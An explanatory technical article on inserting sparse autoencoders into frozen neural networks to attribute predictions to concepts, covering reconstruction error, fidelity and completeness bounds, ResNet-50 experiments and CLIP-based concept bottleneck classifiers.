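# Explaining a frozen model's predictions with an inserted sparse autoencoder

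## How a concept layer is inserted into a trained network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that encodes the internal state of a larger network as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then decodes the list back into an approximation of that state. Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on a finished model and study it separately, looking up which inputs make each number large and trying to name what it represents. They can also insert the SAE into the model. The network runs up to some layer, the SAE encodes and decodes the state at that layer, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from the decoded state. The prediction then depends on the list, so researchers can ask how much each entry contributed.

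Decoding is imperfect, so the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one people use. How well it applies to the original model depends largely on how small that difference is.

### Why not just read the neurons?

A network turns an input into an output layer by layer. Its internal state at each layer is a vector of numbers, the *activation*, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Listing the active neurons would not explain a prediction well, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

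The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network uses more, some must overlap and interfere with each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this arrangement is useful only if few of the things are present at any one time.

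An alternative to inserting a concept layer is to train the network so that each neuron responds to only one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing activations to be very sparse during training, and concluded that it doesn't work for language models. Their toy example has a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network gets that kind right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even though nothing here is in superposition.

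Individual neurons can still be useful units for explaining a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets the language model Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects while every other unit is held at its average value. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to match the full model, which is roughly as compact as the sets found with SAEs. The result depended on a better method of scoring neurons and on using those inside each layer's feed-forward block, right after its nonlinearity. Using the block's outputs instead required sets about 100 times larger. Neurons also have an advantage over any inserted autoencoder because they are already part of the model and so add no reconstruction error. But a short list of neurons can include ones that respond to four different things, so there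 is still a case for a separate list of concepts, though it is weaker than it was in 2023.

### Cutting the network in two

A trained network f can be divided at a chosen layer, called the *split point*. The layers up to the split point form a function h, which turns the input x into an activation z = h(x). The layers after it form a function g, which turns the activation into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) uses this notation to describe a family of explanation methods within a common framework.

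Cutting the network does not change what it computes. Neither part is trained further, because a retrained g might use the concepts in a way the original never did. From here on, g is called the *original head*. The autoencoder at the cut is the only new component in the network.

Where to cut the network is a judgement call. If the cut in a classifier comes just before the last layer, g, the part after the cut, is a single linear map, and concepts can be credited by reading off its weights. If the cut comes earlier, g is a deep nonlinear network and crediting concepts is harder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that a layer near the end should hold many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token.

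In transformers, the architecture behind language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. A cut through the residual stream captures everything that g will receive. If the cut is instead at the output of one layer, only part of the prediction goes through the concepts, because the residual stream also carries information around that layer.

### The autoencoder

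In its standard form the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

c = ReLU(W_enc(z − b_dec) + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec c + b_dec

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the W's are learned matrices, and the b's are learned constant vectors (biases). The vector c is the code. Each of its dimensions is a *concept*, whether or not a person can name it, and the value c_i on a given input is that concept's *activation*. The decoder is linear, so ẑ = b_dec + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where d_i, the i-th column of W_dec, is concept i's direction in activation space. The set of these directions is the *dictionary*. Details vary between papers; for instance, Cunningham and colleagues drop the decoder's bias and use the transpose of the encoder's matrix as the decoder's matrix.

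Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the concept activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. (Cunningham and colleagues also hold each direction at unit length. Without some rule of this kind the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by making the code tiny and the directions long.)

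The penalty also shrinks the values of active concepts. Suppose an activation is a times a unit-length direction, and a single concept with value c has to represent it. The loss is then (a − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = a − λ/2, so even a clearly present concept gets a value that is too small by λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the *top-k* rule, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. This also lets the researcher choose the number of active concepts directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it, and in their experiments it gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. Newer variants of this idea include BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch so that some inputs can use more concepts than others, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold that a value has to pass.

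The code is wider than the activation, often by a lot, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a narrower code. Bricken and colleagues trained codes of 512 to 131,072 concepts on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million concepts for GPT-4. The reason for the extra width is superposition. If the layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, a code that gives each concept its own entry must be wider than the layer.

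A short vector can determine a longer one if the longer one is known to be mostly zeros, so sparsity is needed for recovering the concepts as well as for making them easier to read. Even then, exact recovery is computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one-layer encoder partly because they worried that a cleverer algorithm might find structure that the network itself can't use. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the concepts in a wide code could end up never active. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

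The loss does not include g, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations regardless of how the rest of the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues consider this useful because a concept's effect on the output then serves as an independent check on that concept. However, the autoencoder also uses its capacity on whatever is large in the activation, including parts that don't affect g's output.

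### One pass through the bottlenecked model

With the autoencoder in place, a prediction takes four steps:

1. Run h on the input x to get the activation z.
2. Encode z into the concept activations c.
3. Decode c into the approximation ẑ.
4. Hand ẑ to g in place of z, and take what comes out as the prediction.

If E is the encoder and D is the decoder, the full computation is g(D(E(h(x)))), called the *bottlenecked model*. It is a bottleneck because g receives only what the decoder can build out of concepts. The documentation of the explanation library Interpreto (Interpreto's *Base Classes*) says it uses "concept bottleneck" loosely, because an SAE's code can have more dimensions than the activation it encodes. In a language model, the four steps happen at every token of the text.

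In a made-up example, the activation has two coordinates, z = (3, 1), and the head computes a single score, g(z) = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5. The original model's score is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5.

The encoder has three units:

- c₁ = ReLU(z₁ − 0.2) = 2.8
- c₂ = ReLU(z₂ − 0.5) = 0.5
- c₃ = ReLU(0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 3) = ReLU(−1) = 0

So the code is (2.8, 0.5, 0). It has three numbers, while the activation has two, and one of the three is zero. The third concept stays at zero until z₁ and z₂ add up to more than 6. The dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the decoder has no bias, so decoding gives 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.7, 0.7) = (2.8, 0.5). Both coordinates are too small, the same kind of shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The unchanged head now returns 5.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.6.

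The original model gives a score of 5.5 and the bottlenecked model gives 5.6, so any explanation of how the concepts produced the score applies to the 5.6 rather than the 5.5.

### Rebuilt, preserved, and rightly named

Three questions about an inserted autoencoder are easy to confuse: how well it reconstructs the activation, how well it preserves the network's output, and whether its concepts match their labels.

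*Reconstruction error* is the distance between z and ẑ. In the example, the two differ by 0.2 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other, so the error is about 0.54. Papers often report *explained variance* instead, a score that is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

*Fidelity loss* is the difference between the two models' outputs, here 0.1. For language models, the usual measure is the rise in prediction loss. The fidelity loss in the example is small partly by luck, because the shortfall in z₁ lowers the score by 0.4 and the shortfall in z₂ raises it by 0.5, so the two nearly cancel. If the decoder had returned (2.8, 1.5), the reconstruction error would have been the same size, but the score would have been 4.6, off by 0.9. If it had returned (4, 3), a much worse reconstruction, the score would have been exactly right at 5.5. The direction of an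 error therefore matters as well as its size. A perfect reconstruction guarantees a perfect output, and for well-behaved heads a small reconstruction error limits the fidelity loss, but that limit can be far above the actual loss. When Kůr and colleagues tested several kinds of concept autoencoder, including an SAE, on the image classifier ResNet-50, they found that the errors lay mostly in directions to which the head was insensitive.

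Good results on the other two questions don't show that a label is right. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active concept per input could rebuild every activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Bricken and colleagues checked the label of a concept that seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the concept is active. The share is 98% where the concept's activation is above 5, but only 25% where the concept is barely active, so the label is excellent for strong activations and dubious for weak ones. The concept also misses some Arabic text, such as certain instances of the prefix "al-", where a different concept is active. When they set the concept to zero inside the running model, the model's predictions of Arabic characters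 got worse. This test matters most for explaining predictions, since an autoencoder could in principle learn a pattern in the data that the network doesn't use. The case is convincing, but they picked this concept because Arabic script is easy to define, and most concepts can't be defined by a set of Unicode characters.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

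One study compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions, in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values, on real language models, where nobody knows the true directions. Automated scoring of how well a description predicts a concept's activations gave 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The least restricted version is arguably not very random, since each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees during training. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights also often get interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on real ones. A high average score is thus weak evidence that any particular label is right. Testing what a concept does to the output gives better evidence, and inserting the autoencoder into the network makes that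 test possible.

### Concept bottleneck models trained on labels

The phrase "concept bottleneck" comes from a different design. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) start from concepts that people have chosen and labelled. Each training example has an input, its concept labels and the right answer. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train those neurons to match the labels. The final prediction uses only that layer. The layer has 10 concepts for grading arthritis in knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and 112 for identifying bird species, such as wing colour.

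"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares training the concept part and the prediction part separately, one after the other, and jointly. On x-rays, the best versions had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 grades against 0.441). On bird images, the joint version got 19.9% wrong and the others about 24%, against 17.5% for the standard network. A user can also correct a concept by hand, for example by telling the model that a supposed bone spur is a smudge, and see the prediction change.

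Fidelity is not an issue for a model trained with a concept bottleneck, because there is no separate original model that the bottleneck could misrepresent. The concepts are also named in advance, and one can measure how often the model gets each one right. But somebody has to label the concepts and train the network around them, so this approach does not help a person who wants to explain a network that is already trained.

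Koh and colleagues raised two objections to explaining a network after it has been trained. The first was that such methods offer no straightforward way to intervene on a concept. An SAE largely solves this problem, since its decoder turns an edited code back into an activation that g can use. The second was that the network may never have learned the concepts people care about. When they used linear probes to predict bird attributes from a standard network's activations, the error rate was 9.3%, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. An SAE can't fix this, because it finds whatever concepts help to rebuild the activation, and these may not include one that a radiologist needs, such as "bone spur".

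## An image classifier that keeps its original head

Concept contributions are easiest to work out when the original head is simple, as it is in many image classifiers. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers (one per *channel*) at each location. It averages across locations to get a single vector of 2,048 numbers, and its final layer scores each class by multiplying this vector by the class's weights and adding a bias. If the cut comes after the last block of convolutional layers, everything that follows is *affine*, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

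Kůr and colleagues tested this arrangement on ResNet-50 in a September 2026 preprint. Their way of crediting concepts comes from a 2020 method that used no SAE.

### Splitting a score into concepts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced this method, which they call ICE. The user picks a class and runs images of that class through the network as far as the last grid. ICE treats the vector at each location of each image as a separate data point, and looks for a small set of directions d₁, …, d_k from which it can approximately rebuild all of these vectors:

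z(s) = c₁(s)d₁ + c₂(s)d₂ + … + c_k(s)d_k + e(s)

Here s is the location, c_i(s) is the strength of concept i at that location, and e(s) is the part of the activation that the concepts don't reconstruct. ICE finds the directions and strengths by *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which makes e(s) as small as it can while keeping the directions and strengths non-negative. The activations come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative either, and NMF approximates each one as a sum of non-negative parts. For a new image, ICE keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the strengths. In SAE terms, the weighted sum is the decoder and the solving step is the encoder.

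Each concept has one strength per location, so ICE can highlight where in the photograph the concept is strong. To get the concept's share of the class score, it averages over the locations. Let w be the weights of the class and β its bias, and let a bar stand for an average over the 49 locations. The score is β + w·z̄, and putting the factorisation in place of z gives:

score = β + (w·d₁)c̄₁ + … + (w·d_k)c̄_k + w·ē

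Concept i contributes (w·d_i)c̄_i to the score, where w·d_i is a weight that is the same for every image and c̄_i is the concept's average strength in this image. The last term, w·ē, is the part of the original score that comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The bottlenecked model's score omits only this term, so the fidelity loss has an exact formula here.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with two alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible, and k-means groups the vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with its cluster's centre. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, NMF and PCA lowered accuracy by 2–5%. This figure understates the loss, because every class had its own set of concepts and each image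 had only five candidate classes.

A user study also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept out of five, so guessing would give 20%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they got 74% right with NMF, 66% with k-means and only 38% with PCA, although PCA had the best fidelity of the three.

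ICE's results carry over to SAEs because the two solve much the same problem. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these methods as looking for directions and strengths that rebuild the activations, under different constraints. K-means allows one concept at a time, PCA uses directions at right angles to each other, NMF allows no negative numbers, and an SAE limits how many concepts are active and computes their strengths with a network. The rebuilt activations can still differ a lot from the originals. On the last layer of ResNet-50, the paper reports a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, where 0 would be perfect.

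A concept that helps rebuild an activation may not matter for the prediction. The paper's example is grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. The network may well represent the grass without using it to recognise the dog. A concept's strength therefore isn't enough to explain a prediction, and we also need a rule for its effect on the output.

### Three contribution rules

Let γ be the decoder followed by the original head, so that γ(c) = g(D(c)) is the bottlenecked model's score for the code c. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways of crediting concept i:

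- *Insertion* starts with every concept at zero, switches on concept i alone and records how much the score rises.
- *Occlusion* starts with the full code, sets concept i to zero and records how much the score falls.
- *Gradient-times-input* takes the slope of the score with respect to c_i at the full code and multiplies it by c_i.

All three leave a baseline, γ(0), the score when every concept is off. Ideally, the baseline and the contributions add up to the score.

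In general they don't, and the three rules disagree with each other. But if the decoder and the head are both affine, the rules agree and the sum is exact. To see why, take the SAE's decoder, ẑ = b_dec + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, and a head g(z) = w·z + β. Feeding one into the other gives:

γ(c) = (w·b_dec + β) + (w·d₁)c₁ + (w·d₂)c₂ + …

Write b for the constant in brackets and a_i for w·d_i, so that γ(c) = b + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, and apply each rule:

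- Insertion gives (b + a_i c_i) − b = a_i c_i.
- Occlusion subtracts two scores that differ only in the term for concept i, which again leaves a_i c_i.
- For gradient-times-input, the slope is a_i everywhere, and multiplying it by c_i gives a_i c_i.

The baseline plus all the contributions is b + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, which equals γ(c), the bottlenecked score. ICE's formula is the same, except that it uses the average strength c̄_i in place of c_i. The proof doesn't depend on the encoder, so the encoder can be any nonlinear function, including that of an SAE with a ReLU or a top-k rule.

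The baseline isn't attributed to any concept, and it isn't always small. It depends partly on the SAE's decoder bias, so if that bias is close to the average activation, the baseline is roughly the class's score on an average image. The contributions then explain how this image's score differs from that average.

In the made-up example, the head was g(z) = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 and the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The three weights are therefore 2, −1 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7, and

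γ(c) = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.7c₃ + 0.5.

The code was (2.8, 0.5, 0), so the contributions are 5.6, −0.5 and 0. Adding the bias of 0.5 gives 5.6, which is exactly the bottlenecked model's score. The original model's score was 5.5. The difference of −0.1 is the leftover term from ICE's formula, the head's response to what decoding lost.

### Ranking concepts is easier than adding them up

Researchers often judge an importance measure's ranking of concepts by removing them one at a time, most important first, and checking how quickly the score drops. Fel and colleagues proved that occlusion, gradient-times-input and RISE all give the best possible ranking when the head is affine. RISE repeatedly weakens the concepts at random, then rates each concept by the average score when that concept is kept at full strength.

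But a measure can rank perfectly and still be useless as an account of the score. The example shows this:

| Measure | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three contribution rules | 5.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Slope alone | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| RISE | 5.85 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

RISE ranks the concepts correctly but assigns 2.8 to a concept that lowers the score and 3.05 to an inactive one. The older method TCAV uses the slope alone, which has the right signs but also assigns importance to the inactive concept.

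The *total Sobol index* comes from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). Computing it involves multiplying each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, decoding the result, and measuring how much of the variation in the output depends on concept i, including through its interactions with other concepts. The index is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a concept that raises the score from one that lowers it.

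CRAFT is designed more to find out what a network relies on than to divide up a score. It applies NMF to crops of the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the network is right, so the concepts behind its mistakes show up too. In one case, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear while shovelling snow. A user who wants to know what went wrong may find this more helpful than a list of contributions that add up to the score.

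### Completeness, fidelity and reconstruction

A set of concepts may leave out most of what the network uses, even if the concepts' contributions add up perfectly. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure of how much the concepts capture, called *completeness*. The method trains a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, then feeds these to the original head. Completeness is the resulting accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both.

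Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. Suppose a model checks whether an odd number of ten on/off concepts are present, and each is on half the time. Knowing any nine of them doesn't help predict the answer, so their completeness is 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but choosing between two classes is an easy test. Their measure also compares predictions with the correct labels, so a bottlenecked model could get a perfect score while making different mistakes from the original.

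Kůr and colleagues instead compare the outputs of the two models. They average the reconstruction error and the fidelity loss over a set of inputs, using the root mean square, and call the averaged fidelity loss the *fidelity error*. They also define a *completeness error*, averaged in the same way, as the smallest difference from the original output that any head could achieve using only the concept activations.

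The decoder followed by the original head, called γ, is one of the possible heads that take the concept activations as input, and its error is the fidelity error. The best possible head does at least as well, so the completeness error can't be larger than the fidelity error.

To connect fidelity with reconstruction, we need to know how strongly the head can amplify an error. The *Lipschitz constant* L of g is the smallest number for which ‖g(z) − g(ẑ)‖ ≤ L‖z − ẑ‖ holds for every pair of activations. This inequality applies to each input separately. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root shows that the fidelity error is at most L times the reconstruction error. Putting the two steps together:

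completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

For a single class score, L is the length of the weight vector w. In the example, w is (2, −1), so L = √5 ≈ 2.24. The reconstruction error was 0.539, which gives a bound of 1.20. The actual gap was 0.1, a twelfth of the bound. The bound covers the worst case, where an error of that length points in the direction the head is most sensitive to, and the actual error was almost at right angles to that direction.

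The completeness error in the example is even smaller. The encoder subtracts 0.2 from z₁ and 0.5 from z₂, and as long as both concepts are active, a new head can add these amounts back. The head 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.4 returns exactly 5.5. For such inputs the code loses nothing, and all of the fidelity loss comes from decoding. Switching to the new head would remove that loss, but the explanations would then describe the predictions of a head that isn't part of the original model.

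### Moving the cut back

The proof that contributions add up holds only if γ is affine. It fails if the decoder is nonlinear, or if the cut comes earlier in the network, since the head then contains ReLUs and further layers. It also fails if we explain a probability instead of a score, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

Suppose a truck classifier gives 10 points only if it finds wheels and a cargo bed, so that γ(c) = 10c₁c₂. If both concepts have the value 1, the score is 10. Insertion credits each concept with 0, because neither raises the score alone. Occlusion credits each with 10, because removing either one reduces the score to 0, and gradient-times-input also gives 10 each. The contributions add up to 0 under insertion and 20 under the other two rules.

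Kůr and colleagues call this discrepancy the *additivity error*. The gap between the contributions and the original model's score is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error. They also use the curvature of γ to bound the additivity error. If M limits how fast the slope of γ can change, the additivity error on one input is at most M times the squared length of the code. In the truck example, M is 10 and the squared length is 2, so the bound is 20 and the actual error is 10.

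Another option is *integrated gradients*, which Fel and colleagues use with NMF. It averages the slope along a straight line from the zero code to the full code, then multiplies by c_i. In the truck example, this gives 5 to each concept, and for any smooth γ the contributions add up to the score minus the baseline. The even split is a reasonable convention, but no division of the 10 points can show that the wheels and the cargo bed were both necessary.

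Gradients are also noisy in large vision networks, and Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that they get noisier the further the cut is from the output. CRAFT therefore uses Sobol indices, which need no gradients. When the researchers kept or removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking changed the output faster than TCAV's ranking did.

All of this favours a late cut. On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that the reconstructions and importance rankings tended to improve towards the end of the network. However, a late cut can make the concepts harder to understand. To separate the classes, a network gradually merges its representations of the images in each class, so concepts that were distinct in earlier layers can end up as a single blurred one.

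CRAFT deals with this by taking the 10% of crops that activate an unclear concept most strongly and factorising their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. When people were asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept, about 75% chose the sub-concept. Working at the end of the network is therefore a trade-off, because contributions are exact there but the concepts may be blends.

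### How tight the bounds are on ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues ran their experiment three times with different random seeds. Each time they drew 25,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, fitted the autoencoders on half of them and measured the errors on the other half. They cut the network at two points: after the last block of convolutional layers, where the activation is the full 7-by-7 grid, and just before the final layer, where the activation is the averaged vector. The head is affine in both cases. At each point they fitted PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts.

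The bounds held every time, as they must if the theorems are right. How close the actual errors came to them is more interesting. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound, and after the last block it was about a tenth. The ratio to the bound is the product of two factors:

| Split point | Alignment | Spatial coherence | Fidelity error as a share of the bound |
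|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final layer | 0.25–0.27 | 1 | 0.25–0.27 |
| After the last block | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.09–0.11 |

*Alignment* measures how much the errors point in directions that the head amplifies. With 1,000 class scores, L is the most that the final layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. An alignment of 1 would mean every error lay in the direction of greatest stretch. The observed value of about 0.26 means the errors were spread over many directions, most of which the head amplifies much less.

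*Spatial coherence* matters only when the activation is still a grid. The head averages over the 49 locations, so errors that are too high in one place and too low in another partly cancel. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the error is identical everywhere and the factor is 1. If the errors at different locations were unrelated, the factor would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The measured factor of 0.38 lies between the two, so neighbouring errors resemble each other but still largely cancel.

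The ratios hardly depend on the type of autoencoder or the number of concepts. At a given split point, fidelity error was therefore nearly proportional to reconstruction error, which makes reconstruction error more useful than the loose bound implies. An autoencoder with a 10% lower reconstruction error should have a fidelity error about 10% lower. This pattern was observed in one network and is not guaranteed, since an autoencoder could in principle have a small reconstruction error that lies in the directions to which the head is most sensitive.

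The researchers trained replacement heads on the concept activations to test whether fidelity is lost because of the decoder, as in the made-up example, or because the code lacks the necessary information. One kind refitted the decoder and head together, and the other added a small neural network as a correction. The better of the two reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. For k-means just before the final layer, there was no gain, because almost every image activates a single cluster and the original head already returns the average output for that cluster. A different head might do better, but most of the loss seems to happen when the encoder reduces 2,048 numbers to 50 or fewer, and a new head can't recover information missing from the code.

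With the four affine decoders, the contributions added up to the bottlenecked score to within 0.00002, but that score differed from the original by about 6 points for the class being explained. An explanation can therefore account fully for the bottlenecked score and still be several points off for the model people use.

Only the nonlinear decoder had a noticeable additivity error, which reached 3.5 points for insertion and about 4.5 for occlusion but never exceeded 0.25 for gradient-times-input. The bounds were close to useless here because they allowed total errors of roughly 1,700 to 2,700 points, while the actual errors work out to about 4 to 8. The bounds are also only estimates, because the decoder contains ReLUs, whose slope jumps abruptly, so no finite M exists. The value that Kůr and colleagues estimated from pairs of nearby codes depends on how close the pairs are.

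Better fidelity also didn't guarantee better contributions with this decoder. As the number of concepts grew, the fidelity error fell, but the total error for insertion barely changed. For occlusion, the total error dropped below the fidelity error, but only because the two kinds of error happened to partly cancel, which isn't evidence that the explanation is good.

The SAE in this experiment also differs from the ones interpretability researchers normally use, which typically have more concepts than dimensions. Its code has at most 50 concepts for 2,048 channels, so it compresses the activation about forty-fold. Those concepts also have to distinguish 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog. A wide, sparse code would probably have a much smaller fidelity error, but its errors might lie in quite different directions, so it is unknown whether their alignment would also be about 0.26.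 The theorems apply to a code of any width.

The ratios also don't show how often the bottlenecked model picks a different class. Whether a fidelity error at a quarter of its bound is serious depends on how large the bound is. A 6-point drop in one class's score cuts its odds by a factor of about 400 if the other scores stay the same, but if they drop too, the top class can stay on top. The bottlenecked model's accuracy would settle the question, but Kůr and colleagues don't report it. ICE's loss of 2–5% isn't a substitute, because ICE gave each class up to 50 concepts of its own.

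## Classifiers that replace the original head

Kůr and colleagues trained replacement heads only to find out where fidelity is lost. Other researchers use the replacement as the classifier. The concepts still come from a frozen network, but a new head, usually a single linear layer, uses them to make the prediction in place of the original head. Such a classifier can be accurate and easy to interpret, but its explanations apply only to its own predictions. The original model may predict differently or for different reasons.

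### Naming concepts with CLIP

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced DN-CBM, an early example. DN-CBM builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, so that the vectors for a photograph and its caption point in similar directions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify a picture "zero-shot" (without training a classifier), a user embeds a phrase for each class and picks the class whose vector is closest to the picture's.

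The split point is the image encoder's final output, a vector of 1,024 numbers in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Rao and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 concepts on these vectors, using the images in CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. Each concept's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a word can serve as the concept's name. The researchers embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each concept the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the concept's direction.

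A concept's name is therefore the best match on a list, which may not be a good match. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the list, the names of two bridge concepts became "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, 22 participants found the SAE's concepts more coherent than CLIP's own neurons, but concepts whose directions were far from any word did poorly. Even a coherent concept can have a puzzling role. For example, "toaster" helped to classify one picture as a junkyard, apparently because of a corroded surface.

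The SAE stays fixed after that, and the researchers train one linear head per dataset on the correct labels. Each concept's contribution is its activation times its weight in the head. The head has no bias, so there is no baseline. The table compares the heads' accuracy, in percent, with that of zero-shot CLIP and a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. Places365 contains images of scenes, and the two CIFAR datasets contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

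| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.6 | 38.7 | 75.6 | 41.6 |

DN-CBM unsurprisingly performs close to the probe. Decoding the concepts and then applying the probe is itself a linear head on the concepts, so the best linear head does at least as well as that on the training images.

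### Accuracy is not agreement

On ImageNet, DN-CBM and the linear probe differ by 0.4 points in accuracy. They could disagree on as few as 0.4% of the images, or on as many as 53.8% if they never misclassify the same image. The highest figure is implausible for two classifiers that share CLIP's features, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the true figure.

Zero-shot CLIP, the only classifier here not trained on the dataset, doesn't agree closely with DN-CBM. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 13.3 points lower than DN-CBM's, so the two must give different answers on at least 13.3% of the images. On CIFAR-100, they must differ on at least 25.9%. DN-CBM's contributions can't explain zero-shot CLIP's answers on those images.

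A new head trained on correct labels may not explain the frozen model's predictions, because it isn't trained to reproduce them, including the mistakes. For example, a deployed classifier might label a sparrow a waterbird because there is a lake behind it. A new head on the same features might put a large weight on "sparrow" and classify the image correctly. Its feature contributions would add up exactly to its own output, but they wouldn't show that the lake caused the deployed classifier's mistake. Even if both classifiers gave the right answer, they could rely on different features.

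### Why replace the head anyway?

Many people don't need to explain an existing classifier. They need a classifier they can read, and CLIP doesn't come with a trained one for their task. For them, a new head has real advantages. It is a single layer, so its contributions are exact, and its weights show which concepts favour a class in general. It needs no decoder at prediction time, so decoding errors can't affect the answer, although whatever the encoder lost is still missing. A penalty on the weights controls how many concepts the head uses. (In the experiments above, Rao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy and included zero among the options, so high accuracy and a short list of concepts need not go together.)

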